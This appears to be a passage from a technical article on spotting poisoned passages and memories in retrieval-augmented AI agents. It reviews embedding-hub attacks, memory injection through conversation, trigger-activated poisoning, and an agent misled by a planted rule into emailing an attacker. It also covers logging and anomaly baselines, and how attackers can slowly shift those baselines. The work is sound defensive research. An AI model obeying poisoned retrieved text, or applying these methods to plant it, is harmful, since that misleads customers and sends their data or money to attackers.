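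Li and colleagues proved this for points with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Roughly, the number of dimensions with substantial variance must be large compared with the logarithm of the number of stored points, and no single direction may dominate. The effect weakens as a collection grows, and real collections contain many separate topics. When planted items made up about 1% of the collection and were placed around one overall centre, they filled only about 30% of the top-ten places.

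The researchers therefore divided the collection into thousands of clusters and planted embeddings at the centre of each. This made the attack much stronger, though the results varied by collection. On HotpotQA with one embedding model, 94.4% of queries had at least one planted item in the top ten. On MS MARCO, a collection of web documents, the figure was 46.2% with the same model. Under exact search, planted items filled 68–77% of the top-ten places on HotpotQA and 30–55% on MS MARCO, depending on the embedding model.

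The attack also worsened the answers of a question-answering system built on a poisoned store. The system's F1 score, which measures the overlap between given and correct answers on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on a harder benchmark.

To get these results, an attacker must be able to choose an embedding directly and attach any text to it, as a publisher of a dataset with ready-made embeddings could. Being able to submit a document is not enough. Recomputing the embeddings on import therefore removes the ones the attacker chose. The attacker does not need to know the victim's stored embeddings, however. Li and colleagues also built planted items from public collections of questions, using the same embedding model as the victim. On a collection of 138 million documents, those items appeared for 89.8% of queries. Across 14 smaller collections,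 the method worked well on ten and poorly on four, where questions and documents had very similar embeddings.

A single hub would be easy to see in the support agent's log. A passage retrieved for a tenth of all queries would fill 1,000 slots a day, 500 times as many as the passage about opened laptops. A popular returns page might fill as many, but an analyst could review the few passages with such high counts.

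The Black-Hole attack spreads its effect more thinly. One per cent of a million passages is 10,000 planted items. If they took between 30% and 77% of the agent's slots, as in the exact-search results for the top ten, they would fill 15,000 to 38,500 slots a day, but only 1.5 to 3.9 each on average. Many would be retrieved no more often than the laptop passage. The trace would be much clearer if the company grouped retrievals by source or date of entry, because a dataset imported last week would suddenly supply 30% or more of everything the agent reads.

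### Memory injection through conversation

In memory injection, the attacker gets the agent to write the poisoned record through ordinary use. The record then works like other poisoned records, usually affecting questions about one person or subject. Unlike in the other attacks, the attacker has to plant the record by talking to the agent, so the planting appears in the query log.

MINJA uses a short series of queries to lead the agent to infer a false association and save it. Later queries include less and less of this prompting. The saved entry is brief and plausible.

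In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested whether the attack still works when memory already contains genuine records. Their agent answers questions about hospital patients and uses one memory for all staff. The attack tries to make a question about one patient return another patient's data. The researchers repeated it with 50 differently worded injections.

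| Conditions | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory, three records retrieved | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records, three retrieved | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six genuine records, ten retrieved, more attack queries | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine records were enough to stop most attacks. Sunil and colleagues attribute this to a different condition failing in each model. With GPT-4o-mini, genuine records about the patient outranked the poison, so the attack failed at retrieval. Llama usually accepted the poisoned instruction but followed the correct examples, so the attack failed at adoption.

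Doubling the attack queries from two to four made little difference, while retrieving more records restored much of the risk. But memory held only about ten records in the retrieval test, six genuine and four from the attack, so retrieving ten meant retrieving nearly all of them.

The study is too small to show how well the attack would work in a hospital. It used a single pair of patients and matched records by the number of character edits needed to turn one text into another, whereas most systems compare embeddings. Its main finding still agrees with the MemoryDojo experiments, in which the poison was also retrieved less often when memory was full of harmless material. A new customer's nearly empty memory may therefore be at more risk than a long-standing customer's.

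*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needed only one interaction to inject its message. The message combines many words typical of a subject, such as health, with a short string tuned to make the model give a fixed response. The subject words help the search return the message for varied questions on that subject. Tuning the string required access to the model's weights, so the attack mainly threatens agents that run on open models or models closely related to them.

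On MemoryOS, which stores conversations in several layers, the agent retrieved the poison for 46.5% of questions on the subject and gave the attacker's response in 76.6% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 35.6%. On MemGPT, the corresponding figures were 37.2%, 48.6% and 18.1%. Both systems keep the original text of a conversation. A system that rewrites memories before saving them might destroy the tuned string, although Tian and colleagues suggest an attacker could adapt.

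The agent also retrieved the poison less often over time. On MemoryOS, it did so for about 61% of the first questions on the subject after the injection, but for only about 35% of the first fifty, as newer conversations on the same subject competed with the poison. A falling retrieval count therefore doesn't show that somebody has removed the record, and the count could rise again if the company increased the number of memories retrieved.

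### What each kind of attack changes

The table compares the traces, using the support agent as the example. Some attacks combine several kinds. For instance, an attacker could use a conversation to plant a record that responds to a trigger.

| Kind of attack | Query volume | Retrieval counts | Similarity scores | Text | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-targeted | No change | A few slots a day; genuine passages displaced for one question | Often high for the target question, but not always the highest | A false claim, sometimes with the question's wording or a story about an outdated answer | Change for one question or a few related ones |
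| Trigger-activated | No change until someone uses the trigger | None at first; planted passages may then fill every slot | Low for normal queries, high for any query with the trigger | Examples that pair the trigger with a harmful action | Almost normal without the trigger |
| Broad (hubs) | Customers' queries unchanged; the agent may search again more often | A large share of all slots, possibly spread over thousands of passages | High for many unrelated queries | Can be anything, and may not match the embedding | Get worse across many subjects |
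| Memory injection | One or a few extra queries from the attacker | Concentrated on one person or subject; may fall as memory fills | High for related questions, but genuine memories may score higher | A plausible note or past conversation, sometimes with a tuned string | Change for everyone who shares the memory, on that subject |

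## Measuring normal queries and retrievals when usage is diverse

Most of the traces in the table above depart from ordinary use, so the support company can notice them only if it has a record of ordinary use. Keeping that record is fairly easy, but turning it into a baseline is much harder.

### What to log

Each search should leave enough information for an investigator to reconstruct what the agent read and what it did next.

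| Field | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|
| The customer's question and the search text the agent wrote from it | The two can differ, and a trigger phrase may survive in only one of them |
| Conversation and step number | One question can lead to several searches |
| Identifier, rank and score of the top ten passages, including the five that missed the cut | The lower ranks show which genuine passages a new one has displaced |
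| Versions of the index, the embedding model and the passage text | After an edit, the same identifier may point to different wording |
| Source of each passage, with its write path and date of entry | Totals by source can reveal a bulk import that counts for single passages hide |
| The action that followed, with details such as the recipient or the refund amount | An odd retrieval matters more if money moved afterwards |

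Ten passages per search and 10,000 searches a day make 100,000 short rows, which is not much data.

Missing passage identifiers are hard to recover later. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests that AI agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. The log held the queries but not the documents returned, so they ran queries again to see what the agents would have received. This worked because the service searches fixed snapshots of the web. The support company changes its documents every week, so a query repeated a month later might return different passages, and the poisoned one might be gone.

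Ning and colleagues also had to infer which searches belonged to the same task. Agents often send searches in parallel, so pauses don't reliably separate one task from the next. A conversation number avoids this guesswork and lets an investigator follow the effect of one search on the next. On average, 54% of the words that agents added to a follow-up search had appeared in documents they had already retrieved. A poisoned passage could plausibly steer an agent's next search as well as its answer, though this overlap doesn't prove that the documents prompted the new words.

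The software should write these records at the moment of retrieval. *What Students Actually Ask* (Gupta, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) studied the support system of a large online internship programme in India, which handled 4,093 queries over nine weeks. In that system, 109 fairly long query texts arrived more than once, word for word. For 47 of them, the records link some copies to an FAQ entry and other copies to none. A count from these records of how often each entry was useful would be too low, and by a different amount for each entry.

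### Retrieval that the tool log misses

Many agent frameworks log every tool call, but these logs don't include retrievals if the framework fetches the passages itself and puts them in the prompt, because the agent then never calls a search tool.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines what a monitor can learn from the tool-call log alone. In the main attack, a poisoned document leads the agent to save a false rule about where to send certain emails. In a later session, the agent follows the rule and emails the attacker. Leong also tested a version in which the agent shares a document instead.

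In some experiments, a logged memory lookup was meant to be the agent's only way to get the malicious rule. In all 289 successful attacks in those experiments, the agent made a logged lookup before the email or the sharing. Leong then removed the memory tools and had the framework insert the retrieved text into the prompt. The attack still succeeded in 33 of 40 trials with GPT-4.1 and 20 of 40 with GPT-4o, but the tool log contained no memory lookup that could explain where the address came from.

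The remedy is to log retrieval in the search software as well as in the agent. Leong points out that OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, already has separate record types for retrieval, memory operations and tool calls. A company that uses these record types can see retrievals made by the framework.

A log that lists operations in order does not show which passage influenced the action. In one experiment, the framework delivered the malicious rule through the prompt while the agent's memory held only harmless facts. In 12 of the 40 successful attacks, the agent looked up some of those facts before sending the email. Someone reading only the sequence of operations would blame the wrong text. If the log also recorded passage identifiers and the email's recipient, an investigator could at least check whether the recipient's address appeared in anything the agent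 had looked up.

### Harmless sessions that look like the attack

Leong began with a simple detector that raises an alarm if the agent looks something up in memory before it sends an email. On 2,520 sessions, it flagged 1,879 of the 1,919 in which the attack succeeded and only 40 of the 601 in which the attack failed, often because a defence had stopped it. But all 2,520 sessions contained poison, so the test included no ordinary sessions.

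Leong then collected 4,160 harmless sessions from 13 models. The agent had to write a status email to its team, and its memory contained at most five ordinary facts, such as deadlines. The detector flagged 24.7% of the sessions where looking things up was optional and 57.6% of those where the instructions required it. These averages somewhat understate the false alarm rate, because a quarter of the sessions had an empty memory and were never flagged. Without them, the rates are about 33% and 77%.

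If 1% of sessions were attacks, the detector's precision would be at most 3.85%, or at least about 25 false alarms for every real one. A careful agent should check facts before writing to someone. The support agent, for example, should read the returns policy before it issues a refund, so this kind of detector would flag every refund it handled properly.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models usually consulted memory first, and the detector flagged 76–100% of their harmless sessions. It flagged none from GPT-4.1, which sent its emails without looking anything up. But in another experiment, GPT-4.1 could search memory by meaning instead of asking for an entry by its exact name, and it searched first in 33 of 40 harmless sessions. A company that changes its model or its search tool may therefore need a new baseline even if its customers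 behave as before.

The detector still flagged many harmless emails when it also checked the recipient. Leong gave two models harmless tasks that required an email to a client, supplier or auditor, and they sent 129 such emails. A rule that flags any outside recipient would flag all of them. A rule that also required an earlier memory lookup flagged 58, or 45%. Nearly everyone the support agent writes to is outside the company, so the recipient test would add almost nothing there.

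The latest version of Leong's paper reverses the main practical claim of the previous version, which recommended using the pattern as a first filter before a closer check. It also withdraws a test on newer models, because neither the released code nor the released data can reproduce the figures, and every claim to have met a preset target of showing that at most 10% of successful attacks lack the pattern. The remaining findings are that the pattern accompanies this attack whenever the agent has to fetch the malicious rule through a logged tool, and that it also accompanies much legitimate work.

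### How many queries are new

A company might instead look for unusual queries, or for unusual passages retrieved in response to familiar queries. Both methods compare a query with similar earlier ones, but a new query may not resemble any earlier query. Debbie Weinstein, a Google executive, told a marketing conference that 15% of the searches Google receives each day have never been made before. Google has been handling searches for more than 25 years and now receives over five trillion a year.

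The traffic that Ning and colleagues studied was also varied. Of the distinct queries in the log, 38.38% appeared once and 53.89% appeared at most three times. The 100 most frequent queries made up only 1.51% of requests.

The share of distinct queries that appear once is not the chance that the next query will be new. The Good–Turing estimate gives that chance:

P(next query is of a new type) ≈ n₁ / N

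Here *N* is the number of queries seen so far and *n₁* is the number of types seen exactly once. The estimate works because if we remove one query from the log, it is new relative to the rest only if its type occurs nowhere else, which is true of exactly *n₁* of the *N* queries. The estimate assumes that the next query comes from the same mix as the earlier ones.

Suppose the support agent receives 300,000 queries in a month and 45,000 types appear only once. The estimate is then 15%, so the company should expect about 1,500 of tomorrow's 10,000 queries to be of a type it has never seen. An alarm on every new type would be useless, but ignoring new types would be risky because a query with a trigger phrase like AgentPoison's would probably be of a new type.

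The published percentages for the agents' searches put an upper limit on the estimated chance that the next query is new. Out of every 100 distinct queries, about 38.4 appeared once, 15.5 appeared two or three times and 46.1 appeared at least four times. Together they account for at least 38.4 + 2 × 15.5 + 4 × 46.1, or about 254 requests, so the estimate is at most 38.4/254, or 15%. This is probably too low for new tasks. When Ning and colleagues labelled successive searches within a task, 32% repeated the previous search exactly or almost exactly. A new query that an agent sends twice no longer counts as seen once, which lowers the estimate. Using only the first search in each conversation would give a fairer estimate.

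The answer also depends on what counts as a type. In the figures above, two queries count as the same only if their wording matches. *Semantic caching* uses a looser definition, saving an answer and reusing it for questions with a similar meaning. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) cites earlier studies in which about 33% of web searches and chatbot queries repeated or resembled others. The web studies are more than twenty years old, but the figure suggests that most queries may have no close match even under the looser definition.

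Usage is not always so diverse. Gupta and colleagues found that the interns' questions were narrow. Of the queries answered from the list of frequently asked questions, 56.8% were about one step, submitting a certificate and getting the offer letter that follows. The ten most popular entries accounted for 38% of all uses, while 30 of the 113 entries were used once. If each entry is treated as a type, the Good–Turing estimate is 30/870, or 3.4%. These figures cover only the fifth of queries that the records link to an entry, and the rest may have been more varied. The researchers' classifier could not place 22% of all queries in any category.

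A company should therefore calculate *n₁*/*N* from its own log before it chooses a detector, and try several definitions of a type. With broad types, fewer queries count as new, but small changes are hidden. If the support company put all 1,000 of its daily questions about returns into one type, a false answer to the two questions about opened laptops would affect only 0.2% of the questions in that type.

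Invented queries are a poor substitute for logged ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 real queries from a working RAG system with three sets written by language models. Only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences, and 8.8% were single words. Single-word queries almost never occurred in the invented sets, so a baseline built from those sets could flag a normal query such as "refund" as an anomaly.

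A company also can't safely use another system's baseline. The real queries in that study had a median length of 5.5 words, whereas Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026) describes more than 258,000 queries from scientists that were seven times as long as traditional searches. Searches written by agents also differ, and caching may work less well for them, according to *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026).

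Even within one service, the agents' behaviour depended on the task. In the log that Ning and colleagues analysed, agents looking for facts requested an average of 7.7 documents per search, and agents looking for instructions requested 37.3. Repeated searches made up 34% of the steps in fact-finding tasks and 18% in reasoning tasks. When an agent repeated a search, the two sets of results overlapped by 78%. An agent that keeps searching for the answer to one question can therefore retrieve the same passage several times in a minute, which looks like a surge of interest. Counting the conversations in which a passage appears, instead of the number of times it is retrieved, removes this effect.

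### When most passages have no history

With 50,000 slots a day and a million passages, the support agent retrieves each passage an average of 0.05 times a day. Assume for the moment that all passages are equally popular and that retrievals arrive independently. The number of retrievals of one passage in a day, *X*, then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events:

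P(X ≥ 3) = 1 − e^(−0.05) × (1 + 0.05 + 0.05²/2) ≈ 0.00002

That chance is very small, but with a million passages, about 20 would reach three retrievals on an ordinary day.

| Retrievals in one day | Passages expected to reach that number by chance |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 48,800 |
| At least 2 | 1,200 |
| At least 3 | 20 |
| At least 4 | 0.25 |

The simple baseline described at the start divides a passage's retrieval count for the day by its daily average and raises an alarm when the result exceeds ten. For a passage with an average of 0.05, a single retrieval gives a result of 20, so the rule would flag all 48,800 passages the agent retrieved that day. Raising the threshold to four retrievals would cut chance alarms to about one every four days, but it would miss a planted passage that the agent retrieves twice a day.

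Collecting more history improves the averages slowly. The relative uncertainty in an average is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of retrievals behind it. To know a passage's average to within about 10%, the company needs 100 retrievals, which would take 2,000 days. After a month, about 22% of passages would have no retrievals, so their average would be zero and a retrieval count couldn't be divided by it.

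*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) describes a check for a sudden rise in retrievals of a long-dormant document but does not test it, because that would require data from a system in long use. The same arithmetic suggests that a simple version of this check would face about 10,900 passages every day that were retrieved by chance after going unretrieved for thirty days.

Real passages are not equally popular, which makes a single threshold worse. Suppose half the slots go to 5,000 popular passages, so that each averages five retrievals a day. About 4,400 of them would reach three retrievals on a normal day. Their usual rates are easy to measure, because each passage collects about 150 retrievals a month, enough to estimate its average to within roughly 8%. The other 995,000 passages would average 0.025 retrievals a day. Poison aimed at a seldom-asked question is likely to compete with these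 passages, which have almost no history to compare it with.

Counts are steadier when passages are grouped. A set of 20,000 repair manuals with average popularity would fill 1,000 slots a day, and chance would usually change that total by only about 32. A rise to 1,200 would stand out, but a single planted passage that added two slots would be too small a change to distinguish from chance.

### The price of separate baselines

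Another way to handle diverse usage is to group customers who ask similar things. Repair shops want part numbers and private customers want refunds, so each group should have a more uniform baseline than the two combined. The drawback is that each group needs enough data for its own baseline.

Suppose the company wants a false-positive rate below 0.01% per query, which is one false alarm a day at 10,000 queries. It runs the detector on *n* clean queries and gets no alarm. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of such a quiet run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can be 95% confident that the rate is below *p* once this chance falls to 5%:

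(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For *p* = 0.0001, *n* is about 30,000. The company receives that many queries in three days. If it splits its customers into 50 equal groups, each group sends 200 queries a day and takes 150 days to send 30,000.

One false alarm during the run raises the requirement to about 47,000 queries, or 237 days per group. Groups rarely send equal numbers of queries, and one that sends ten a day would need more than eight years. Showing only that the false alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 queries with no false alarms, which each of the equal groups would send in a day and a half.

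Testing only the overall rate can hide a problem in one group. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of queries from one of the 50 groups and none from the others, the overall rate would be 0.01%. The daily false alarm would always involve the same kind of customer, and analysts might learn to dismiss it.

The calculation also assumes that the queries are independent. Leong revised the paper's confidence limits because some of its trials were not. In one experiment, all 50 successful attacks showed the lookup pattern. Treating them as independent trials put the upper limit on the true rate of successful attacks without the pattern at 7.1%. But the 50 attacks came from only 28 distinct scenarios, and repeats of a scenario tended to have the same result. Counting scenarios instead of attacks raised the limit to 12.1%. Likewise, 30,000 queries that include many copies of the same question, or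 many retries by the agent, provide less evidence than 30,000 independent queries.

There is usually too little data to build a baseline for each customer. Among the 1,434 interns who used the support system, 42.9% asked exactly one question and the median was two. A statistical model can partly compensate by starting each customer or small group at the overall average and adjusting that estimate as their own data arrive. This describes the group better, but checking its false-positive rate directly still takes just as many clean queries.

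These figures all depend on knowing that the test queries are clean. If an attack is already under way, the company may learn to treat its effects as normal. A 150-day test also requires keeping customers' questions for that long, which privacy rules may forbid, and the customers and documents could change in that time.

### The same detector on two corpora

What looks normal depends on the documents as well as the users. Thornton planted poisoned texts in two collections and compared four ways of finding them. One collection held 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a computer security forum, and the other held 96,561 Wikipedia articles. In both collections, the planted texts dealt with security topics, such as ways to bypass a login.

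Thornton scored the detectors with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if either precision or recall is very low.

| What the detector measures | F1 on Wikipedia | F1 on the security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval for sensitive rather than harmless queries | 0.632 | 0.171 |
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Distance from the average embedding of the corpus | 0.182 | 0.014 |
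| Documents that are unusually often retrieved together | 0.182 | 0.003 |

The check for rare words did fairly well on Wikipedia because terms such as "bypass" and "injection" are uncommon there, but they are common on the security forum. The support company has a similar problem, because a false passage about opened laptops would use the same words as its genuine pages on returns. A detector that performed well on a general benchmark might therefore find nothing.

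Thornton calls these detection results exploratory, and the comparison between the two collections began with only nine attacks on each. The F1 of 0.010 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's report that the rare-word check caught 66.7% of the poison on the security forum at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about 68 false alarms. Even if there were only three poisoned documents and the check found two, F1 would be 4/73, or 0.055, over five times the score given as the best. At the same false-positive rate, the check caught all the poison on Wikipedia. The detector probably worked less well on the forum, but the fortyfold gap in F1 may exaggerate the difference.

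The detector with the best scores looks at how the system uses a document instead of what the document contains. For a document *d*, it calculates

ratio(d) = f_sensitive(d) / (f_sensitive(d) + f_harmless(d))

where the two frequencies show how often the system retrieves the document for sensitive and for harmless queries. A ratio near 1 means that almost only sensitive queries retrieve it. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the method caught 66.7% of the poison on Wikipedia and 16.7% on the forum. Thornton converts that rate to 9.7 and 6.8 alerts a day. These numbers equal the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of documents, so they describe one full scan of each collection per day. A daily scan of the support agent's million passages would produce 100.

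To use this ratio, someone must first decide which queries are sensitive. The support company could list refunds, changes of bank details and warranty claims, but an attack on a subject outside the list would score low. A legitimate refund policy would score close to 1, because customers mostly need it when they ask about refunds.

This ratio is also unreliable when counts are sparse. If all passages were equally popular, about 47,600 of the 48,800 retrieved in a day would be retrieved exactly once, and a passage with one retrieval can only have a ratio of 0 or 1. If one query in ten were sensitive, about 4,800 passages would have a ratio of 1 after a single retrieval. The company would have to wait for more retrievals before trusting the ratio, and a rarely used passage may not get them for months.

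### The gap between unusual and malicious

Security researchers met many of these problems in computer networks long before RAG existed. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why systems that learn normal network traffic and flag departures from it were common in research but rarely deployed. Most deployed systems looked for known attack patterns instead.

Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has already seen than at recognising something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has only examples of normal activity and must treat everything else as suspect, so it works well only if those examples cover nearly everything that normal users do. Network traffic is usually too varied for that. Sommer and Paxson noted that even basic properties, such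 as data volume or connection length, vary far more over short periods than people expect. Averages over hours or days are steadier, but small events disappear in them, just as the laptop passage disappears in a total for its source.

They also described a *semantic gap* between detecting unusual activity and knowing whether it is an attack. The operator has to make that judgement, which often depends on local policy, because one organisation may forbid what another encourages. Even a low rate of false alarms can make a system too expensive to run, since an analyst must investigate each alarm. Sommer and Paxson did not consider anomaly detection hopeless, and advised researchers to aim at a narrow, well-understood threat and to find out why a detector works before trusting it.

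The point about diversity applies to some RAG systems more than others, depending on their users. It applies to the ag.ents' searches that Ning and colleagues analysed, where the top 100 queries made up only a small share of the traffic. It applies less to the interns' support desk, and a company with similarly narrow demand could reasonably try a baseline that would fail where queries are more diverse.

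The semantic gap carries over more completely. Leong's detector correctly reported that an agent had consulted its memory before sending an email, but this was little help in judging whether the email was malicious. In one respect the gap is wider for a corpus than for a network, because some network attacks contain code that no honest user would send, while a poisoned passage can be identical to an honest page that has gone out of date.

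But the support company can investigate in ways that a network operator usually can't. The suspicious passage stays in the corpus, where an analyst can read it and look up its source. The company can also run the same query with and without the passage and compare the answers. If they differ, the passage is changing what customers are told, which is more useful to know than that its retrieval count is unusual. An honest correction would also change the answer, so the comparison can't show whether anyone meant harm.

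The company can partly avoid the problem of diverse customer questions by asking its own. Suppose it runs the same 1,000 questions every night and records which passages come back. Any difference from the night before must come from the documents or the software. If the question about opened laptops is on the list, the planted passage will appear as a new entry in that question's top five on the first night, although it fills only 2 of the day's 50,000 slots. Weekly document updates will also cause many harmless differences. The list covers only the questions somebody thought to include, so it will not contain a trigger phrase that only the attacker knows.

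## Updating the baseline as users, documents and attackers change

Asking the same list of questions every night keeps only the company's own queries constant. Its customers, documents and software keep changing even without an attacker, which is called drift, so a baseline measured in March may be inaccurate by June. Updating the baseline corrects for drift, but it can also make the effects of an attack part of what counts as normal.

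### What honest change does to the logs

| Cause | What the support company would see |
|---|---|
| New users | Unfamiliar wording and subjects; passages that nobody needed before start to fill slots |
| Product launch | Questions and retrievals about one product grow from zero, mostly for newly added passages |
| News, such as a recall | A sudden rise on one subject that fades over days or weeks |
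| Seasons | Rises that come back every year, such as returns after Christmas |
| Bulk import | Many passages with the same date of entry; older ones drop out of the top five although the questions are the same |
| Re-cut passages | Old identifiers vanish and new ones appear without a history, although the text is the same |
| New embedding model | Every similarity score changes, and many rankings with them |
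| Changed retrieval settings | Totals jump; fetching eight passages instead of five adds 30,000 slots a day |

Legitimate changes to a knowledge base can be very large. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compares two snapshots of the files behind LangChain, a toolkit for building language-model applications. The main repository shrank from 11,037 documents in October 2024 to 3,628 a year later, and its share of the documents that supported answers to benchmark questions fell from 50.9% to 24.8%. A monitor that tracked retrievals by source could easily have flagged this reorganisation as an attack.

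Switching to a new embedding model makes retrieval worse if the stored passages keep their old embeddings. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) simulated such upgrades on three collections of a million texts. Searching the old index with the new model found only 59–72% as many of the right texts as searching a fully re-embedded index. When the old embeddings came from a much simpler method, the figure was 21%. Some operators re-embed their documents gradually, so the index holds both kinds of embedding for a while, which makes a similarity threshold set before the upgrade unreliable.

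The company needs to know whether the queries, the documents or the right answers have changed. If a popular product brings more warranty questions, retrieval counts rise, but each reference question still returns the same passages. If an import changes the documents, the reference questions return different passages.

The right answer to a question can change without affecting any count or similarity score. For example, if a new law extends the returns period, customers may ask the same question and the agent may retrieve the same page, which is now wrong. Someone who knows the law therefore has to check the answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces that work by combining a few human labels with many from a language model. In its question-answering tests, this shortened the time to an alarm, and more accurate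 labelling models shortened it further.

### Frozen and rolling baselines

A frozen baseline keeps the values from one trusted period, so false alarms increase as the company adds products and customers. A rolling baseline, such as the average of the past 30 days, adjusts to these changes, but it also adjusts to anything else that happened in that period, including poisoning.

Suppose a passage's retrievals grow by 2% a day. Once the growth has lasted a month, each day's count divided by the average of the previous 30 days is

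30 × 0.02 / (1 − 1.02⁻³⁰) ≈ 1.34

The ratio stays at 1.34 while the growth continues, so an alarm set at 1.4 never goes off. After 90 days, the agent retrieves the passage 5.9 times (1.02⁹⁰) as often as at the start. A frozen baseline would show the whole increase.

Normal adoption of a new product produces the same curve. If a new dishwasher sells well, retrievals of its genuine warranty page may grow 2% a day for three months. Retrievals of a false warranty page planted at the launch would grow at the same rate, because the same customers' questions retrieve both pages, so neither baseline can distinguish them.

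### How far an attacker can move a baseline

Researchers studied gradual poisoning of detectors before retrieval-augmented agents existed. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, evaluated ways to corrupt a detector of unusual network traffic through its training data, and developed a defence. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much data such an attack needs against a simple detector. The detector averages past data points and flags any new point more than a fixed radius from that average. Because it keeps updating the average, an attacker can add points just inside the boundary to shift the average towards an attack that the detector would otherwise flag.

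Let *n* be the number of points in the starting baseline, *i* the number of points the attacker adds and *D* the distance the average moves, measured in radii. In the worst case, where the attacker supplies all the new data,

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n) if the detector remembers everything

D = i/n if it keeps a fixed number of points

An attacker therefore needs at least 19*n* points to move the average by three radii if the baseline has unlimited memory, but only 3*n* if it uses a rolling window. The difference is small for short distances. Moving the average by 0.18 radii takes about 0.20*n* points with unlimited memory and 0.18*n* with a rolling window.

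Legitimate data slows the attacker down by pulling the average back. If the attacker supplies a fraction *ν* of the new data, the expected displacement stays below ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov used this limit to calculate how much traffic an attacker would need for 20 kinds of web server attack, which lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. The required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% of all traffic. When they simulated the attack that needed the most, it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

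15% of the support agent's traffic would be 1,500 queries a day, which the company might notice. But if a subject that gets 20 queries a day has its own baseline, 15% is only three queries. Separate baselines may suit diverse users better, but each one is easier to poison.

The limit on the attacker's share may also protect a corpus less than it appears to. An attacker who wants to distort a record of web traffic has to keep sending traffic, but a passage planted once enters the retrieval log every time an honest customer's question retrieves it, so customers generate the data that make the passage look normal.

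Some detectors have resisted gradual poisoning. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) attacked a neural network that monitors sensors in industrial plants and retrains regularly on recent readings that raised no alert. Their attacker knew everything about the detector but could not hide any of the ten relevant attacks in a water-treatment dataset. A later study, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), reports successful poisoning under the same retraining rule, so excluding readings that raised an alert is not a dependable safeguard. Customers' questions also lack the physical constraints that tie sensor readings to each other.

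An attacker may instead want to cause false alarms. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that injected data can imitate drift when none is occurring, or slow a system's adjustment to a real change. If the company rebuilt its baseline after every alarm, the attacker could influence the timing of the rebuilds.

Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, perhaps for a day, before adding it to the baseline. The operator first checks how many items in a separate clean set the updated detector would flag, and stops the updates if the rate is too high. In their tests the normal rate was 0.1% and a limit of 0.5% worked well. This check suits a detector built around one average, because an attacker who shifts the average leaves honest data outside the boundary. A planted passage whose own count slowly rises would probably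 not change how many clean items are flagged. These studies used web traffic, network traffic and industrial sensors, and none tested a retrieval log.

### Comparing like with like

One remedy is to tie each baseline to a version of the index. When the company rebuilds the index or changes the embedding model, it starts a new baseline instead of comparing scores between versions. If it updates the index weekly, it needs three days of clean queries to confirm a false-positive rate below 0.01%, which leaves only four days to use the baseline before the next version. Baselines for small groups of customers would never be ready before the next update.

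The company can also adjust for known events without starting again. *Temporal anomaly detection* (2017) uses the time of day, the weekday, recent activity and whether a software update took place to predict how unusual the activity should look, then scores only the departure from that prediction. Both methods assume that the update itself was clean, so poison imported alongside 10,000 genuine passages is part of the new baseline from its first day.

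Reference questions can cover this gap, because the company can run them just before and just after each change. The comparison needs repeats, since a language model may answer the same question differently even when nothing has changed. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, put 400 questions to a system that searched one part of a web collection, and then to the same system with access to all seven parts. Each question ran twice at each size. A language model that did not know which answers came from which version judged whether they agreed:

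excess change = disagreement between versions − disagreement within a version

= 21.125% − 10.875% = 10.25 percentage points

About half of the apparent change was therefore ordinary variation. Checking average accuracy would have missed nearly all of the rest. The share of answers that matched the reference fell by only 1.5 points, because 46 of 800 comparisons lost a match while 34 gained one.

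On 40 of the 400 questions, the two earlier answers agreed, the two later answers agreed, and the earlier and later answers differed. A successful poisoning could produce the same pattern. If answers to the support company's 1,000 questions changed at the same rate, staff would have 100 changed answers to check after the import. Comparing passages would narrow the search even less, because the average question kept only 1.19 of its eight documents and no question kept all eight.

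A sevenfold expansion is much larger than a weekly update, so the company should normally see fewer changes. The number of reversals also depends on the questions, since a second set of 200 had only five. Ning's test contained no poison and did not cover splitting documents into different passages or changing the search method, so how well reference questions expose an attack remains unmeasured.

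The method assumes that the list covers the questions an attacker would choose and that the first set of answers was right. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes similar tests for model updates, describes coverage and threshold choice as unsolved problems. It also notes that providers of hosted models rarely disclose which version is running. The company should therefore compare retrieved passages as well as answers. If an answer has changed but the passages retrieved for it have not, the likely cause is the model or chance.

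### Detecting slow change

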